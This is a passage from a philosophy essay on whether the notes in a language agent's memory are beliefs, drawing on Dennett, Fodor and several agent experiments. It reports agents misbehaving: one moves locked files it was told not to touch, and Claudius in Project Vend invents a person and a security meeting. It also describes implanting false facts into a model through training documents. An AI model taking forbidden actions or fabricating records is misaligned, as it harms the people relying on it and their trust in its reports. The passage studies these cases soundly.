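For question answering, even the records mattered little. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, Qwen3 32B answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 after each alteration. Apparently, the model could rely on what it had learned in training. So a stored sentence can have a large effect in one task and almost none in another, even for the same model. It is reassuring for an overseer that notes mattered so much in Hangman, where they held something private to the agent, but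 general advice in the file is a less dependable guide to what the agent will do.

### False notes that persist

In 2025 an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a 1990s adventure game. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the scaffold, which kept a list of goals in the context, replaced the detailed history with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticised the play and looked for mistakes.

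At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player must bring him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead. The original game contains no tea, but the model had evidently learned about the remake in training, and the agent spent many hours looking for some.

Engineers call the worst form of this problem context poisoning. False statements get into the goals and the summary, and the model reads them on every turn and repeats them in its next summary. The agent can then pursue an impossible goal for a very long time. At times it let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, because losing that way would transport it elsewhere. The critic didn't reliably help, because it read the same context and sometimes contributed to the fixations.

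It is natural to say that the agent believed it needed tea, but it is harder to establish whether its notes kept the error going, because the model's training also favored that error. If someone had deleted every mention of tea from the notes, the model might have written the goal again an hour later. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It avoided several of the earlier mistakes, which suggests that training was at least partly responsible for them. Deleting the false goal from the notes of some copies of the agent and leaving it in others would show how much the notes contributed to the error.

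Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports a stranger case, in which an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the full history of the business wouldn't fit in its context. On March 31st it described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that helped run the experiment. No such person existed. The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

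Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

If the note changed what Claudius did, it helped Claudius return to normal. A false belief can do the same for a person, who may calm down after accepting a wrong but comforting explanation. But the date alone might have been enough, or the employees' objections, which the model could also read. Anthropic writes that it doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The episode happened once, and nobody ran a copy of Claudius without the note for comparison.

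### Influence and belief

Even if an experimenter ran those copies and found that the note affected what the agent did, the note might work like a speed-limit sign, which changes what drivers do only because they read it and form their own beliefs about the limit. Beliefs normally change when new evidence contradicts them, and a further experiment could test whether the note does too.

Mouseli and Moayedi's *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this. An agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching any locked ones. From time to time, a background program locked or unlocked a file and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent's context always contained the whole history, so the model could work out which files were locked.

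The researchers found 75 moments at which the agent's latest note about a file correctly described it as unlocked, then told the agent that the lock had switched. Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases when the notes were in its context, but in only 10 when they weren't. In 75 other cases, where a note correctly described a file as locked and nothing had changed, keeping the notes reduced forbidden moves from 19 to 3. The notes made the agent more likely to act as if they were accurate, even after it had been told that a lock had switched.

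Mouseli and Moayedi measured how much the agent changed its actions to suit an announcement, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall response in the right direction. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 with notes and no reasoning. It scored 0.33 when it could reason before acting, but it still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. The models tested were small, and most current agents do reason before they act. People also fail to combine two pieces of information. The stored sentence behaved more like a belief when the model reasoned before acting.

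An accurate sentence wasn't always enough either. In another test, the researchers placed a correct table of every file's lock status directly before the model's next command, again without letting it reason. Qwen3-8B then tried to move or delete files 101 times, and 32 of those attempts targeted locked files. With its own reasoning instead of the table, it made 3 such mistakes in 52 attempts. Someone who believed a file was locked and wanted to leave locked files alone would not normally try to move it.

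The researchers also changed the reasoning itself. They prepared 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When they gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for the unlocked history, it moved the file in 43 of the 114 locked histories. With its own reasoning, it never did. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. This seems to count against the idea that each sentence is a belief with its own effect on action. A defender of that idea could answer that the edit came too late, because the rest of the text already contained a decision, and a person who has decided what to do may not go back over the reasons.

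## What does the intentional stance say?

Mouseli and Moayedi's agent had an accurate table of locked files right before its next command, but it still tried to move some of those files. Whether it believed the table depends on what belief is. One group of philosophers would decide by looking at how the agent behaves across many situations. For them, the contents of its memory matter only through their effects on its behavior.

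Daniel Dennett's version of this approach is the best known. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) starts from two opposed opinions, that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal condition that a good enough examination would reveal, and that it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett accepts something from both. He thinks that whether someone has a belief is an objective fact, but that people can detect it only by using a certain method of prediction and seeing how well it works.

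### Three ways to predict

Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and compares it with two others. In the physical stance, people predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, people assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. They can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, they can no longer assume it will work as designed and have to use the physical stance.

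To take the intentional stance toward something, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation. As a rule, it ought to believe all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. One also works out what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion.

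Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively using the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, the system believes a proposition if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour.

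Without some restriction, everything would count as having beliefs. For example, a lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does.

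Isabella seems to meet this requirement. Nobody could predict her Valentine's Day party from the currents in a data centre. A programmer taking the design stance can do better, by reading the scaffold's code to foresee which memories it will retrieve and pass to the model. But knowing that engineers trained the model to continue text doesn't help much in predicting whether Isabella will order balloons or invite a customer. The programmer could guess that the model will write whatever suits a character who is planning a party. Turning that guess into a prediction requires working out what such a character would do, given what she knows and wants, which means taking the intentional stance.

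The intentional stance doesn't always succeed in Smallville, where some residents who had expressed interest in the party never planned to go. Dennett expects such failures because no one is perfectly rational, and he judges the method only by how well it works overall. To test it fairly, one person could predict Isabella's next fifty actions from her goals and observations while another predicted them from the code.

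### A pattern and its exceptions

Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers who have no better way to predict behavior. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss that the stockbroker could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks this pattern is there whether or not the Martians notice it.

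In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions.

The same measure can be applied to Isabella's behaviour, here with invented numbers. Suppose a log records 100 of her actions, each of them one of 64 possible actions. A plain list takes 6 bits per action, or 600 bits. Now suppose that it takes 60 bits to state that she is planning a party, and that this narrows her likely actions to 8. Each entry then needs one bit to show whether the action is among the 8, followed by 3 bits if it is and 6 if it isn't. If *k* of the 100 actions fit the plan, the total is

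60 + 4*k* + 7(100 − *k*) = 760 − 3*k*

With 80 fitting actions the message takes 520 bits, so the plan describes a real pattern. With 50 it takes 610, and the plain list is shorter. Another description, such as that she is a cafe owner in mid-February, might work just as well. Dennett allows for that, because one real pattern doesn't exclude another.

This calculation uses only the log of what Isabella did, so it doesn't require reading her memory file. Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps predict when the chair will tip over, but it may lie in the air beneath the seat, and no one would find it by taking the chair apart.

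### Davidson, Stalnaker and Marcus

Donald Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he focused more on language. He held that someone who interprets a speaker from scratch has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together. If a stranger says the same word whenever it rains, we would naturally guess both that he believes it is raining and that the word means rain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

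This applies to the altered BabyAGI, which writes a poem when its task list contains an instruction not to write one. An interpreter in Davidson's style would conclude that "not" doesn't have its usual meaning in that list. The interpreter would then have found the translation function that the defence of stored sentences needed, but found it by watching the agent.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. Robert Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire are one example. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that someone believes in a state of affairs if and only if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it obtained. Because the belief is in a state of affairs, such as a door's being locked, the believer needn't have any sentence about it. A dog that no longer pushes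 at the door could have this belief.

On many theories of these two kinds, language agents would have beliefs, and, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, so would simpler systems that produce no language.

### Beliefs without sentences, and sentences without beliefs

These theories therefore support the claim that the agent has beliefs and plans, but they give much less support to the claim that its stored sentences are those beliefs and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect the two claims by arguing that having a sentence in memory comes with the right dispositions. But the same disposition can have different causes. Glass and biscuits are both disposed to break, glass because of how its atoms bond and biscuits for other reasons. Similarly, Isabella's stored sentence might give her the disposition to prepare a party, but engineers could have given her the same disposition by fine-tuning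 the model and leaving the file empty.

Dennett gives an example of a belief that is not stored as a sentence in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), an essay on Jerry Fodor's theory of inner representations. A designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting its play, since an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program's code or data amounted to an instruction or statement about bringing the queen out early. The tendency resulted from everything else the program did.

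Language agents could easily have such tendencies. If the agent that searched for tea in *Pokémon Blue* had kept searching with no mention of tea in its notes, an interpretationist would have said it still believed the guard wanted tea.

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett uses the opposite case to argue that a belief needs other beliefs around it. He imagines surgeons writing a single false belief into a man's brain, that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When someone asks for the brother's name, the man has no answer. He may realise that something is wrong and take the statement back. Or he may keep repeating it while insisting that he is an only child, in which case it is hard to say that he believes it.

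Anyone can do this surgery on a language agent with a text editor. Unlike the man, a language model would probably make up a name and a job for the brother, and a reason for not having visited lately. If the agent stored these inventions and acted on them, for example by buying a birthday card, an interpretationist would soon have to accept that it believed it had a brother. The inserted sentence would then have caused the belief, but the belief would consist in all the behaviour that followed.

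In *True Believers*, Dennett expects some loose version of Fodor's theory that there are sentence-like structures in the head to prove correct, because brains cope with endlessly many new situations and language is the only known model of a system that could do this. But he insists that the pattern in a person's behaviour is distinct from a matching pattern in the brain, and that evidence for the first isn't yet evidence for the second. In his view, an inner state is a representation because of its role in regulating a system whose behaviour we can already predict from the intentional stance. Isabella's sentences might well meet that condition, but they would do so because she is a believer, and being in English would not be enough.

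Dennett also suspects that talking makes people overestimate how sentence-like their beliefs are. Speech forces people to be more exact about what they think than they were before anyone asked, as when a diner orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett uses the word "opinion" for the special case of betting on the truth of a particular sentence. Isabella's notes seem closer to opinions in this sense. On his account, her beliefs would also include things nobody wrote down, such as that her guests will come in through the door.

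### The locked door

An agent that manages a building might have the sentence "The storeroom door is locked" in its memory, yet send a courier to the storeroom without arranging for a key and book a cleaner to work inside. If asked to keep a valuable parcel safe, it might avoid the storeroom because anyone could walk in. This agent believes that the door is open by Dennett's test and by Marcus's, although the formula that equates believing with storing a sentence implies that it believes the door is locked.

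A single action wouldn't have shown this. An agent that tries the handle may believe that the door is locked and want to make sure. Interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together, so they can always keep attributing the same belief if they change the desire. But the decisions about the courier, the cleaner and the parcel involve quite different goals, and the belief that the door is open explains all three. An interpreter who insisted that the agent believes the door is locked would have to invent an odd desire for each decision.

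The case is harder if the agent, when asked about the door, retrieves the note and answers that the door is locked, because answers are behaviour too. People can also say one thing and act on another. An employee may sincerely tell visitors that the office has moved to a new filing system but keep going to the old cabinet. Dennett thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. An overseer can still use the note to predict the agent's answers, but would need its record of past actions to predict where it will send the next courier.

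### Thermostats, chess computers and robot vacuums

Critics often complain that interpretationism attributes beliefs too freely. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning, and he refuses to draw a sharp line between real believers and the rest, though he does describe a difference of degree. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. Suppose engineers add a camera that detects shivering people, enough geographical information to infer that it is cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more sensible to say that it has beliefs about this particular room.

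On this scale Isabella is well above a thermostat. Her notes include the names of the cafe and her neighbours, and she would not function smoothly in another town. But all her contact with Smallville is through text, so she could not tell it from a different game that supplied the same sentences. A person has many more ways to notice a change of surroundings.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), objects that a coherent story about beliefs may still be false. We can explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to find dust, but he denies that this describes anything real. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue might be crunching data instead of pondering moves. This objection depends largely on the assumption that a system can't be doing both. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that people are also biological machinery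 at one level of description, and that this doesn't make it wrong to explain their votes by their beliefs.

List changes Dennett's view in one respect. He treats the success of the intentional stance only as evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. This makes it easier to avoid ascribing agency to systems that lack it, because other evidence can outweigh the first impression. The inside of the system also matters again, because if behaviour is only evidence of belief, an investigator may look for the states that play the role of beliefs, and can examine the sentences in the file as part of that search.

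DeVita also worries that words such as "belief" suggest human psychology to anyone who hears them. He proposes replacing them with neutral diagrams. In one, a query goes to a body of information and produces an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. In another, which stands in for desire, the system ranks possible outputs relative to a goal. The first seems a reasonable description of a model answering questions. But to predict Isabella's afternoon, one would need to fill in the goal in the second, and "goal" already belongs to the vocabulary he wants to avoid.

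### When behaviour shifts with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. An interpreter looks for a system that pursues the same goal by different means as circumstances change, and may not find one if slightly rewording a prompt makes the model behave very differently.

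They sketch two replies. The first is that each session with a model may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote the day before. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply risks repeating the mistake with the lectern. Almost any answer can count as an attempt to please someone, so the goal predicts little until the interpreter can say in advance what would please this user.

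Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which ChatGPT played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The GPT-3 version tended to offer more if it had played the responder earlier. They take this sort of adjustment as a sign that models can plan around other players, but a sceptic could call it one more case of earlier text changing the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest measuring how stable a model's strategy is when the prompt changes, which would help to separate the two readings.

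They are also cautious about agents built on language models. Coding agents often write a plan in bullet points and then follow it, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. But the user sets the goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first doubt seems weak, since employees also pursue goals set by others. The second doesn't apply to agents like Isabella, whose notes carry over from day to day.

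Stored sentences may be the interpretationist's best answer to instability. In the Hangman experiments, an interpreter could attribute a definite belief about the secret word only to the agents with private notes. The notes made their behaviour regular enough to interpret, and notes can do this whether or not they are beliefs. The third doubt remains, because a model that reacts differently to two wordings of the same note will be unstable however reliably the scaffold stores the note.

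### Experience and the use of a word

Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, holds that someone who fully believes something is disposed to act and think in certain ways and to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise when the belief turns out to be false. A being with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case. If language agents have no experiences, they are at best borderline believers. A related theory of desire is stricter. It holds that wanting something to be true is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that felt nothing would have no desires.

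Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that if intelligent aliens contacted humanity, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. That seems right about everyday judgment, though Schwitzgebel could reply that people would be assuming that the aliens had experiences. Schwitzgebel's view also suits the agent that calls the door locked and treats it as open, because he can say that the agent has part of the pattern for each belief without having to choose between them.

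Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, focuses instead on how people should use the word "belief". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that when he denied that models literally have beliefs, he meant that the word isn't always appropriate for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word was originally used for creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look and report back, but a plain chatbot can't. The word needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, web searches, program execution and finally a body, real or simulated.

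Isabella can walk a simulated figure to the refrigerator, find it empty and change her plans, so she is fairly close to the cases that words like "belief" were first used for. It is less clear that the sentences in her memory are. In ordinary speech, people say that a person believes something and that a diary records it. If usage is the standard, calling Isabella a believer is easier to justify than calling an entry in her file a belief.

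### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models do without first settling whether they have minds. On his definition, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to give meaning to a new term. An interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can deny this and still accept that a coding agent quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, and that attributing this quasi-belief helps to predict the commands it will use.

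Instability is also a problem for quasi-beliefs, since behaviour that made no consistent sense could not be interpreted. Chalmers thinks current models have enough of a consistent core to support many quasi-beliefs, even if they have none in some areas.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. ELIZA matched keywords and turned people's statements into questions. The difference between ELIZA and a language model seems to him to be more than one of degree, and he thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs. An interpretation scheme would exclude ELIZA if it required an advantage over the design stance. Someone who knows ELIZA's short list of rules can predict its replies exactly, and will also predict that it makes no sensible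 use of what it is told, unlike something that wanted to know more.

DeVita calls explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs hollow, psychological in name only, and warns that they could overlook states in an AI system that have no human counterpart. Such explanations do leave the mechanism unspecified, including what the stored sentences contribute. The agent that treats the locked storeroom as open quasi-believes that it is open, whether its file contains a sentence to that effect, the opposite sentence or nothing about the door.

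## Can an English sentence in a file be a mental representation?

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, and that the representation must have the right effects on what one thinks and does. So a representationalist, unlike an interpretationist, can't decide whether an agent believes the storeroom is open without looking at its file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give representationalism special attention because most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it, according to Schwitzgebel, whom they quote. The view also gives stored sentences their best chance of being beliefs themselves, and not just causes or signs of beliefs.

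In Jerry Fodor's version, called the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar, which isn't English or any other spoken language. To believe that it is raining is to have a sentence of this code in one's head that means it is raining and has the effects a belief should have. The hypothesis explains why anyone who can think that Klaus admires Maria can also think that Maria admires Klaus. Both thoughts use the same parts in a different order.

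Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents satisfy this hypothesis, and that in their case the language of thought is English.

### Fodor's three conditions

In 1987 Fodor wrote that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it postulates states that meet three conditions:

- The states are semantically evaluable, so that a belief, for example, can be true or false.
- They have causal powers.
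- The generalisations that people rely on in everyday explanations of behaviour are largely true of them.

The sentence "The refrigerator is empty" in Isabella's memory is true or false, but so is the same sentence in a phrase book. An English sentence means what it does because of how English speakers use the words. Fodor's inner sentences couldn't get their meanings that way, since nobody speaks the inner code, so he tried to explain their meanings by what causes them. Isabella's note partly fits that account, because the game server's report of an empty refrigerator led to it. No such report led to John Lin's opinion of Sam Moore, which the researchers typed in.

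Stored sentences also have causal powers, though their strength varies widely. A private note of the secret word made a large difference in Hangman, but replacing general lessons with nonsense often made very little difference. Fodor's condition doesn't specify how much influence a state must have.

The condition about everyday generalisations is harder to meet. People who want something, and believe an action will achieve it, tend to take that action if nothing prevents them. Isabella's notes about her party and her shopping fit this well. People also tend to give up a belief when they learn that things have changed, but Mouseli and Moayedi's agent often failed to do so when its notes described a newly locked file as unlocked. Fodor asks only that the generalisations be *largely* true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that language agents qualify, but this depends on the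 model, because the sentences follow these generalisations only if the model handles the sentences roughly as a person would.

### Does a note need a reader?

The main objection to an English language of thought is that Fodor's inner sentences work without anyone reading them. If a mind contains the sentences "If A then B" and "A", a simple mechanism can match the shapes of the two A's and write down "B" without using the meaning of either letter. Fodor wanted to explain how a purely physical brain could move sensibly from one thought to the next. If his explanation relied on a little reader in the head who understood the sentences, it would also have to explain that reader's thoughts.

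The scaffold has no such mechanism. It stores a sentence whole, scores it and copies it into the context. If the file contains "The refrigerator is empty" and "If the refrigerator is empty, Isabella goes shopping", the scaffold won't derive a third sentence from them. The model has to read them first. Perhaps, then, the belief is the state the model enters when it reads the sentence, and the sentence only causes that state, as a shopping list does for a shopper.

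Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's representations in its activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that it computes while processing text. They hypothesize that these activations can refer to things in the world and be true or false. They focus less on the text that the model produces.

Translation helps illustrate the objection. Suppose someone replaced all of Isabella's notes with French versions. A current model would have little trouble reading them, and she would probably go on preparing her party. A mechanism that matched the shapes of English words would fail. The English and French notes are alike in how the model interprets them. A defender could reply that the same belief can be written in two forms, but this weakens the case for identifying the belief with an English sentence.

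The best reply is that human memories also need processing. What someone has known for years leaves a lasting trace in the brain, but that trace does little until the brain retrieves it. Recall also involves reconstruction, since people fill gaps in their memories with things they know from elsewhere. Yet people still have their beliefs when they aren't recalling them, even when they're asleep. The model converts the note's words into numbers and does arithmetic on them, so it isn't a little person, and in a sense the note does act by its form.

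This reply shows that a belief can need retrieving and processing, but one difference remains. Isabella's file doesn't include what a refrigerator is or that shops sell food. The model supplies that knowledge from its weights, which aren't written in English. If the note is Isabella's background belief and the model's state when it reads the note is her judgment, then much of her thinking takes place in some form other than English, even though her memory is written in English.

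### Combining with other beliefs

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich asked what separates beliefs from the other information that a mind uses. One of his examples was the rules, presumably stored in a speaker's brain, that help the speaker tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Even if her own brain stores that rule, she won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the rule isn't available to her for that kind of reasoning. A belief, by contrast, can combine with practically any other belief to produce a new one.

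Stored sentences do well on this test in principle, because the scaffold can place any two entries in the context together and the model can draw a conclusion from them. In practice, few pairs of entries appear together. A file of 1,000 sentences contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a context with room for 20 sentences holds 190 of them, or about one in 2,600. If the party is on February 14th according to one note, and the cafe will be closed for repairs that day according to another, the model can detect the conflict only when both notes are in its context.

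People also fail to connect things they believe, sometimes for years. Stich requires only that beliefs *can* combine, so his requirement doesn't exclude notes that happen to stay apart. Dennett was willing to treat the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early as a belief. Stich's requirement seems to exclude that tendency, because the program couldn't use it as a premise for anything.

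### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

Isabella's file gives the time of her party as 5 to 7 p.m. Presumably she also believes that it will be over by midnight, that it won't take place at the pharmacy and that fewer than a million guests will come. None of this is in her memory, so if believing something means storing a sentence that expresses it, she believes none of it.

This is a problem for representationalists about people too, since no brain can store a separate sentence for every number of guests who won't come. They usually answer that a person has a core of explicit beliefs and implicitly believes whatever follows from them quickly and easily. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models, between explicit beliefs, which are propositions a model has taken in directly from its training data, and implicit beliefs,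 which it reconstructs by combining information or reasoning by analogy.

If Isabella has implicit beliefs, they depend on her model as well as her file. A strong model might immediately infer from her notes that three of her guests have to be elsewhere at six o'clock, while a weak one might never infer it. Isabella's beliefs would then differ between the two models even though her file was the same. A defender can't avoid this by counting everything that logically follows from the notes as a belief, because then anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem.

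Most unwritten beliefs are harmless for an overseer, since people and models draw the same obvious conclusions. A conclusion that is easy for the model to draw but hard for the overseer could cause trouble. For example, a few dozen notes about when employees come and go might together imply that nobody watches the server room on Thursday evenings, though no single note contains that fact.

### Degrees of belief

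An ordinary note doesn't record how sure the agent is, which can lead to mistakes. In an example from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent calls an online service several times, gets no answer, and stores the conclusion "API X failed." From then on it avoids the service and never discovers that the service was only busy.

Their system, BeliefMem, stores rival conclusions, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supports it, and gives the model the rivals and their numbers together. A conclusion on a new topic starts between 0.7 and 0.9. If a later observation supports it with strength Δ, its value rises from *p* to

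1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

with an upper limit of 0.99. So a conclusion at 0.7 that receives support of 0.8 rises to 0.94. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the value drops to 0.25.

Liao and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent running on Qwen3-Next-80B. The agent succeeded 22% of the time without memory, 54% with the best of six other memory systems, and 60% with BeliefMem. When the researchers withheld the probabilities at retrieval, success fell to 52%, so the model apparently used them to some extent. In another test, they planted false conclusions in the memory, and BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a memory without probabilities.

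These numbers are only loosely degrees of belief. Liao and colleagues call them confidence scores and warn that they aren't calibrated, so conclusions scored at 0.7 needn't be true 70% of the time. Their formulas could also give two incompatible explanations of the same failure starting scores of 0.7, although the probabilities of incompatible explanations can't add up to more than 1. The drop to 0.25 is also cruder than rational updating. Suppose there are only two possible explanations, one with a probability of 0.99, and a new observation is three times as likely if the other is true. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the first explanation should fall to about 0.97.

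A number written in a note is also part of what the note states. Being certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads is different from being half sure of something. Being half sure shows in the risks a person will take. To test whether an agent has degrees of belief in this sense, an experimenter could change only the number beside "API X failed" and count how often the agent tries the service again.

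### Four criteria and one note

The tests so far come from thinking about people, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model is enough like a belief to count as one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion by degrees. They devised the criteria for a model's internal states, but one can also try them on a sentence in an agent's memory, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

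Accuracy requires the representations to be mostly true on subjects where the system ought to get things right, because true beliefs should help explain its success. Isabella's note, like many others, came from the game server's report of what was in front of her, so most of these notes were true when the scaffold stored them. A few outdated notes wouldn't matter much.

Coherent representations should be roughly consistent with one another, give the same verdict on two sentences with the same meaning, and extend to combinations of sentences. If Isabella believes that the refrigerator is empty, she should also believe that there is nothing in it, and reject the claim that it is full. Her file might contain neither sentence, so the model has to make these connections, and phrasing can affect how it responds. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports tests of 16 models in which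 some expressions of belief persuaded the models more consistently than others, even when they introduced the same facts. That is reasonable where the expressions differ in meaning, as "is sure that" and "suspects that" do, but style alone shouldn't matter.

Uniformity means that one method of decoding works for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that models' internal representations fall short of this. The note does extremely well, because a reader can decode a sentence about refrigerators, parties or the mayor just by reading it, except in odd cases such as the task list that stores everything in reverse. But Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly to help people who want to measure beliefs, so it is a good reason to value notes but a weaker reason to think that notes are beliefs.

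Use requires the system to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Suppose researchers alter its internal representation so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model then picks the newspaper, it was using that representation. The equivalent test for Isabella is to change "empty" to "full" and see whether she calls off her trip to the shop.

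Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, though they expect the question to matter more for models with lasting memory. Isabella's note is stable enough to meet such a requirement.

If Friedman and Duede (2026) are right, a note could do well on all four criteria without being a belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they point out that the criteria don't separate belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent and build a consistent case on it while privately having doubts. They say beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake, so they recommend changing the evidence and the stakes and watching what the system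 does.

### Facts from a prompt and facts from training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts and put it under this kind of pressure to test how deeply it held them. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

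The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- For editing, they used a method called AlphaEdit to change particular associations in the model's weights.
- For further training, they generated 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on both.

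One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write a program to run a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks come close to Stich's test, since the model had to combine the new fact with other things it knew. Editing did badly, but prompting and further training both did well except on some of the most implausible facts.

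The difference between prompting and training showed when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the further-trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently weaken the trained beliefs either.

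Like a prompt, a stored note reaches the model as text in its context. So these results suggest that an agent can act on a note and combine it with its other knowledge, yet abandon it when someone questions it. That looks more like acceptance than belief. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told the model to pretend that a fact was true. The model went along with the fact in ordinary questions but did poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning.

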